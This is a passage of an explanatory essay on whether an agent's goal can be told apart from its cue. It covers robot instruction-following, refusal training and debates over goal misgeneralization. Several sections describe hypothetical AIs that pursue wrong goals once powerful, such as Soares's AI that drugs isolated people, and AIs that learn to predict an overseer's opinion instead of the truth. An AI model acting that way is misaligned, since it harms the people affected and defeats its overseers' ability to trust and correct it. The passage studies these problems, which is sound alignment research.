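Their own method treats the two routes separately. It measures how much each pathway contributes to the velocity v by blocking it and noting the change. If v_g is the contribution of the grounding pathway and v_d that of the direct one, the new velocity is

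$$\tilde v=v+5\,v_g-v_d$$

This does not set the overall weight of the instruction, but it changes which of the instruction's two effects moves the arm. In the Object tasks with moved targets, the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the requested object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Its success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues chose the multipliers partly on starting positions that were also in the final tests, which may have inflated the gains somewhat, but the gains are probably too large for this to explain all of them.

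A robot can get better at following requests while getting worse at finding objects, as happened with APT, another method in the comparison. APT, which requires further training, raised the rate at which the robot reached a newly requested object from 44.6% to 50.1%, but lowered the rate for moved objects from 62.6% to 54.9%.

### Teaching a robot to refuse

If a robot is told to fetch a red mug and there isn't one on the table, it should take nothing and say so. Recordings of successful tasks contain no examples of this, so some researchers create them. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) uses a large model to write, from a picture, a command that the robot cannot carry out, along with an explanation. The command may mention an object or colour missing from the scene, require a movement the arm cannot make, or be unrelated to the situation.

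*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) distinguishes a missing object from a false premise, such as a request to close a drawer that is already closed. A robot can detect that an object is missing only if it has looked for the object named in the request, so training it to refuse depends on grounding more than it improves grounding. A robot that reaches for a mug at a remembered place behaves the same whether or not the mug is there, until its gripper closes.

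Refusal can also become a new shortcut. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies robots that search a building for an object that may not exist. Simply adding a "not found" option can make them give up before they have explored enough to know whether the object is there.

A robot can fail to act without refusing. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) pairs each impossible request with a possible one in the same starting situation. It counts a robot as refusing only if the robot can do the possible task and withholds that task's movements when given the impossible request. Otherwise, a robot too clumsy to pick up anything would be counted as refusing.

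### What "the mug" refers to

In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, it was unclear which object the designer meant the agent to reach. An instruction removes that doubt, because a person who asks for the red mug has said which object she means. The instruction does not determine what the robot pursues, however, and a robot that fetches the salad dressing after receiving "xxx" is not pursuing anything the words describe.

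Even a robot that follows instructions can reproduce the ambiguity of agents A and B. If ℓ is the instruction, the score of an object with appearance x becomes

$$S(x,\ell)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,U(k\mid \ell)$$

Suppose every mug in the recordings was red. The robot is told to pick up the mug, but it passes a white mug and takes a red bowl. It may have understood the word and mistaken the bowl for a mug, which is an error in P. Or it may have seen the bowl correctly but learned that "mug" means something red, which is an error in U. The instruction is clear to the person who gave it, but the recordings fit either meaning of "mug".

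The experimenter can now run a new kind of test, in which she changes the words and leaves the scene alone. She could put a red bowl beside a red mug and ask for the bowl. If the robot reliably takes it, the robot can tell bowls from mugs, and the trouble in the other scene probably lies in what it has learned to link with the word "mug". But a network may use shape for one word and not for another, just as the grayling butterflies used colour when feeding and not when chasing females. In that case, saying that the robot has a poor detector for mugs and saying that it has the wrong idea of what "mug" means would describe the same connections in the network.

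In π0.5, the words for the wine bottle act through two routes. They direct attention to the bottle wherever it stands, and they also send the arm to the place where it used to stand. Blocking the route tied to the old place makes the phrase work more like the name of an object, and blocking the route that directs attention to the bottle makes it work like the name of a place.

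## When a goal can be told apart from its cue

Researchers could separate the wine bottle's influence on π0.5 from that of its old location by blocking parts of the network. The cases of the yellow ball, the beer bottle and the lead pellet can also be described in two ways, but in some of them nobody has found two parts to separate. One might conclude that in such an agent, misperceiving the target and wanting something else are the same thing.

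### The argument that goal and cue are inseparable

The argument for that conclusion runs as follows.

1. An agent's behaviour depends only on the composite of its detector and its preference, so many pairs of detector and preference fit the same behaviour.
2. In a simple agent, nothing besides behaviour determines which pair is the right one.
3. An error is perceptual rather than motivational only if something determines that the detector is at fault and the preference is not.
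4. So when a simple agent goes to the wrong object, no fact makes its error perceptual rather than motivational.

If the argument is sound, the question has no answer, and calling the agent mistaken or badly motivated is a choice of words. This is a stronger claim than saying the answer is hard to discover.

The first premise holds even for an agent with no biases. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), considers an ideal reasoner that always picks the action with the highest expected value. This agent acts on its estimates of the things it cares about, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour how far those estimates are from the truth. Nor can the observer tell how much the agent values things that its choices never affect. For example, a woman may care whether a stranger on another continent is happy, but her choices won't show it if none of them affect him. *Machine Theory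 of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the term "underdetermination problem" for the general difficulty of learning a person's values from behaviour.

How much this premise supports the conclusion depends on what "behaviour" means. If it means what the agent did in a limited set of scenes, the premise is true, but the agent's behaviour in a new scene may fit only one of the two descriptions. Adding the sonar showed this, because agent A then went to the red key while agent B kept heading for the ball. If "behaviour" means everything the agent would do in any scene, with any extra instrument, the premise holds only because one can always invent a preference to match.

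One can do the same with people. Suppose a man waves at someone in a familiar coat, sees a stranger's face and lowers his hand. Most people would say that he mistook the stranger for a friend, though his behavior also fits a goal of waving at that coat until an unfamiliar face appears above it. If the first premise were enough to rule out errors of perception, it would rule out his error too. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which has to explain why a simple agent is different from him.

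### What else could settle it

An agent's history might help tell its goal apart from the cue. Millikan and Neander both take the content of the frog's signal from natural selection, but they disagree about whether the signal is wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet. History therefore settles the question only if one has already chosen between their theories.

Examining the agent's internal structure is more promising, though it does not always help. The second premise seems true of the husky classifier, which computes a single weighted sum and has no separate part for a preference. But the network in the cheese maze has a signal that tracks the cheese and does not always determine where the mouse goes.

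A defender of the argument can reply that an engineer may cut any computation in two and call the first half a detector. This is a fair reply if the computation has a single use. It is weaker if the agent uses the first half for several things. Suppose an agent deals with 20 kinds of object in five tasks, which include fetching things, avoiding them and counting them. If its score for each object in each task were a separate preference, describing the agent would take 100 numbers. But suppose a detector gives object i the signal p_i, and task j gives that signal the weight u_j:

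$$S_{ij}=p_i\,u_j$$

Now 25 numbers reproduce all 100 scores. A researcher who found this pattern could change the network's internal signal for one object and check whether that object's scores in all five tasks changed in proportion. If they did, the division between detector and preference would not be arbitrary.

The pattern would still not show whether the detector's signal p stands for keys or for yellow things, because the numbers would be the same either way in rooms where every key is yellow. Internal structure can show that an agent's choice has two parts without showing which part is at fault.

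The third premise assumes that an error must belong to either the detector or the preference. If the frog's signal both describes the world and directs action, as Millikan suggested, the conclusion is correct about the frog, but it means only that the frog's error does not divide into a part about perception and a part about wanting.

### Four signs of a goal beyond the cue

The second premise is true of some agents and false of others, so each case needs evidence. An agent probably has a goal beyond its cue if it corrects itself on closer inspection, can recognise the target by other features, uses the same detector for other purposes, or behaves on arrival in a way that fits the target and not the cue.

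The digger wasp corrects itself by leaving a stick that does not smell of honeybee. Gull chicks correct themselves more slowly, losing interest in flat models as they grow. The beetle, however, stays on his bottle, and the agent that followed a partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order kept following it as the penalties accumulated. The main objection to treating self-correction as a sign of a goal separate from its cue is Tinbergen's explanation that the wasp merely lacks the trigger for its next response. Similarly, an agent that drops a yellow ball after touching it may simply like things that are yellow and jagged. This explanation becomes less plausible as more kinds of evidence change the agent's course, especially kinds it never met in training, because the supposed liking must become more complicated to account for each one. Failure to self-correct, on the other hand, proves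 little about an agent that has no memory, such as the one that chased pictures of keys.

In Dretske's example, an animal can find food by sight, by smell or by the sound of a bowl, so it doesn't rely on a single cue. The nearest case among the trained agents is the CoinRun network, which still avoided many buzzsaws after researchers removed its buzzsaw feature, though a buzzsaw is a hazard and not a target. The hen that ignores a chick she cannot hear lacks this flexibility. A sceptic can say that several cues are one longer cue, so that the animal wants whatever looks, smells or sounds a certain way.

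An experimenter could answer the sceptic by adding a cue that no reward has ever followed. She lets an agent that can still learn discover that keys jingle, without rewarding it for approaching the sound, and then hides a key behind a screen. If the agent goes to the jingle, either it takes the sound as evidence of a key or the sound has become attractive through its association with keys. To find out which, she could make keys worthless and play the jingle again. The agent should lose interest at once if it was using the sound to find keys, but should still approach if it had come to like the sound.

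There is little evidence that an agent uses the same detector for other purposes. As far as anyone has shown, the maze network uses its cheese signal only for approach. An arm that fetches a bowl on request, and otherwise leaves it alone, seems to use one detector under two instructions, but it may only be recalling a different place for each instruction. Even clear evidence of shared use would not settle whether the target is keys or yellow things, since agent B could use a yellow detector for fetching, avoiding and counting. Failing to find a shared use also doesn't prove that an animal lacks the ability, as the grayling butterflies showed.

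The same cue may trigger both an agent's approach and what it does on arrival, so its behaviour on arrival may not reveal its goal, though it often looks like the most direct evidence. The beetle tries to mate with the bottle, which makes sense if his goal is a female but not if it is a shiny brown object. Yet selection fitted his mating behaviour to females whether or not anything in him represents them. Robot arms close their grippers on empty air where a bottle used to stand, which suits the goal of grasping a bottle better than that of reaching a place. But an arm that imitates recordings will close its gripper at the end of a reach because the recorded arm did so.

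This sign could not have appeared in most of the maze experiments, because the episode ended as soon as the agent touched an object. Experimenters could change that by requiring the agent to carry its key to a lock. An agent that took the yellow ball to the lock and tried to open the lock with it would be treating the ball as a key, and a simple preference for yellow would not explain this behavior.

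### Goals about hidden variables

Wentworth's essay also describes how a formal model could represent a goal beyond the cue, as a goal about a latent variable. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers from what it observes. With a camera, for example, the agent observes pixels and infers whether the object in view is a key. Wentworth argues that most human values depend on latent variables. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, even though a smile is often their only evidence.

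If an agent's preference is about the variable "key" and it uses colour only as evidence about that variable, then the goal and the cue are different parts of its model. Agent A has this structure. What the variable corresponds to in the world is a further question, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem. The variable seems to the agent to refer to something outside its model, but that thing may not exist. His example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, nothing could satisfy her wish.

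Agent A has the opposite trouble, because its variable could stand for too many things. It infers "key" from yellow alone, so the variable matches yellow things at least as well as keys. A designer may label it "key", but the label has no effect inside the agent. To know what the agent wants, we therefore have to know what its variable stands for, and philosophers ask the same question about the frog's signal.

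Wentworth thinks that some variables in an agent's model correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, are a pattern that recurs all over the earth, and someone who examines one tree learns something about the others. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice the same pattern. This suggests a way to tell whether an agent's variable corresponds to keys or to yellow things. If the agent uses the variable to predict that a thing will fit a lock, feel hard and jingle, it corresponds much better to keys. If the agent uses it only to predict a reward on touch, there is little reason to prefer either reading.

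The pointers problem also affects machines that try to learn what a person wants. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but she cannot rank it lower for killings that no picture shows. Because her rankings depend on what the pictures show, the AI may infer that she wants mass killings kept out of the news, when her goal is that nobody be killed.

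Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions would not solve the problem, because she cannot foresee all their effects. If the AI relies on her model of the world, it will repeat her mistakes. It could use a better model of its own, but that model may not contain anything that corresponds to the variables her values depend on.

### The dispute over "misgeneralization"

Researchers also disagree about whether to call these failures misgeneralization. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected to the word in a forum post, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He describes two AIs that behave in training as though they wanted to make people happy. One does pursue happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases, so once it is powerful enough it puts people in separate cells and fills them with opiates. The other never pursued happiness in any sense. It wanted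 a mixture of other things, including energy and memory, and these wants happened to produce kind behaviour until its circumstances changed.

Soares considers the word misleading for both AIs, but more so for the second, which he compares to primates that became intelligent and invented condoms. The primates had not extended a concept of genetic fitness in the wrong direction, because they had never pursued such a concept. The remedies also differ, since the first AI needs a better concept of happiness, while the second has to be brought to care about one particular concept.

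He worries that people who treat the two as the same problem will expect both to disappear as AI improves. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people should not count as making them happy. But an AI can understand what people mean by a word and still pursue something else, because the part that understands need not be the part that selects its actions. The mouse that goes past the cheese is a small example of this.

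One commenter replied that Soares's two AIs differ only in degree. Both have the wrong goal, and whether it counts as one clean concept or a bundle of smaller wants depends on the terms used to describe it. Agents halfway between A and B raise a similar doubt, because it isn't obvious where one description should replace the other.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defended the word "misgeneralization." He thought Soares took generalization to be an agent's mental act of extending a concept. Byrnes uses it to mean only that an agent gets its rewards in some situations and then acts in others. For him, the "mis" means that the result differs from what the programmer intended, as when a programmer says her software did the wrong thing. His critic in that exchange still thought the word suggests a naturally correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization" instead, but then worried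 that it sounded like malice.

Another defender used CoinRun. On this view, only a "behavioral goal" misgeneralizes, so an observer can say that "get the coin" stopped fitting the agent's behaviour without deciding what the agent wanted. This makes the word easy to apply, but it no longer distinguishes A from B.

Lauro Langosco, whose paper with colleagues popularised the term, took a narrower line in the same discussion. If the designers rewarded an AI for making people happy and it does so with drugs, it is still doing well by the reward, so he would say that they had specified the wrong reward. He would call only the second AI a case of goal misgeneralization. He also conceded that the definition in Langosco and colleagues' paper is flawed, because it compares two different kinds of thing. The reward function in training assigns numbers to states of the training environment, S, and the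 agent's actions in it, A. An inner goal may instead assign numbers to states of the agent's own model, M:

$$R:\;S\times A\times S\to\mathbb{R}\qquad\qquad G:\;M\to\mathbb{R}$$

To tell whether G matches R, we must first specify which parts of M correspond to which parts of S, which is the pointers problem again. Langosco added that extending a training reward to situations outside training is doubtful, but he knew of no less flawed definition. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* makes the related argument that if a learned algorithm itself optimises for something, the objective it pursues cannot strictly agree with the one its designers trained it on.

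### When a better model makes the failure worse

The distinction matters to anyone trying to repair an agent. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, illustrate this with an agent that plans using a transition model, which predicts how its actions will change the world, and a reward model, which scores the predicted results. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement can make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

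Suppose the reward model scores yellow things, and the transition model is poor enough that only half of the agent's plans succeed. After a failed plan, the agent wanders and reaches the other object in the room half the time. With a blue key and a yellow ball present, it fetches the key in 25% of episodes. If a better transition model makes 95% of its plans succeed, it fetches the key in only 2.5%. Tests in the original rooms would not reveal this drop. If each of those rooms contains a yellow key and the agent finds it by accident after half of its failed plans, its success rate there rises from 75% to 97.5%.

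Some planners have separate parts for these jobs. PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, learns one model that infers the current state from past observations, another that predicts how the state will change, and a third that predicts reward. It tries out many sequences of actions in these models before it acts. Agent A's fault would be in the first model and agent B's in the third, so better recognition of keys would fix A, but B would still head for the ball.

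However, the parts may not divide the work as their names suggest. The reward model might itself treat yellow as a sign of a key, and then a mistake about what an object is would lie in the part that is supposed to hold the goal. Ngo and colleagues say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. They define an internally represented goal more broadly, as a set of outcomes that a policy consistently favours and pursues by predicting what will bring them about. This definition can also cover a single network with no separate reward model, though they consider it an open question how far existing networks of that kind plan in this way.

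### Planners that check their targets

Another repair is to add a component that checks the agent's targets. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents in which a generator proposes future states to aim for. The main test is a game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. Some proposed states are impossible, such as a scene with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach, such as being without the sword after picking it up, because the game does not let the agent put it down. In one planner, Skipper, about 3% of the generated targets were impossible and about 5% were unreachable in this way.

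Their evaluator estimates D(s, g), the number of steps the agent will need to get from state s to target g. After each step to a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

$$D(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D(s',g)$$

D is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends first. The estimate of D therefore becomes 3 for a target three steps away and keeps growing for an unreachable one. The evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps, so it can reject a target the agent has almost no chance of reaching in time.

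An evaluator trained only on targets the agent had reached would not learn to reject invented ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained their evaluator on the generator's proposals and on states from other episodes. They trained Skipper on 50 layouts of the game and tested it on new ones. With the evaluator, Skipper made fewer plans that relied on unreachable targets and succeeded more often. A second planner, LEAP, improved in the same ways in another environment.

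Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this repair reduces failures of both capability and goal. The argument rests on how the planner works, because the experiments counted infeasible targets and task success but did not measure the two kinds of failure separately. It is convincing when the wrong target is one the agent cannot reach. A planner that purposefully pursues an impossible state has a bad target, and rejecting that target removes the failure.

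The yellow ball would pass the check because the agent can reach it easily. The evaluator tests whether a target is possible, and has no information about whether the designer intended it. If the planner's value estimate favours yellow things, rejecting the impossible ones leaves it more time for the possible ones, which is the effect Ngo and colleagues warn about. The two claims are compatible because they concern different faults in the planner.

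### What ambiguous training cannot rule out

No repair of this kind tells a designer which goal her training produced. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the conditions under which training leaves the goal open. Let U be the reward used in training and Ũ some other goal. Training is ambiguous between them if, in every distribution σ of situations that it includes, the same policies π are best for both:

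$$\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U]$$

Suppose also that in some other distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. The paper proves that if a training method can produce any agent that is optimal in training, it can produce one that pursues Ũ in that distribution. The rooms with yellow keys are ambiguous in this sense. Adding rooms that contain a blue key and a yellow ball removes the ambiguity, so the theorem no longer applies, but imperfect training can still leave an agent that seeks yellow objects.

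The result depends most on the assumption about the training method, because inductive bias may keep real training from ever producing some agents the theorem allows. The theorem therefore shows that there is a risk, but not how likely it is. The maze agents that differed only in their random seed suggest that the risk is real.

The paper applies the result to an AI that answers questions. An agent trained to say whether a piece of code is correct may learn to report whether it is correct or to predict what a human engineer would say. Correctness is the target and the engineer's opinion is the cue. The two policies differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for her to find. If she never errs in training but would err elsewhere, a method that does not favour one capable agent over another may produce one that predicts her opinion. If she makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable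 pattern, every fully capable agent will predict her opinion, because doing so earns more reward.

These results set aside most of what makes agent A hard to classify. The paper assumes that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, which removes the pointers problem, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. It also relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They proved that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that acts optimally under every change to its surroundings must have learned how those surroundings really work. Such an agent could not go on mistaking balls for keys. But the theorem allows us to infer accurate beliefs from behaviour only if the agent's goal, the other half of the composite, is already fixed.

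The impossibility result covers only training whose feedback depends on what the agent does. The paper expresses hope for methods that base feedback on what happens inside the network, which might distinguish agents that behave alike in training.
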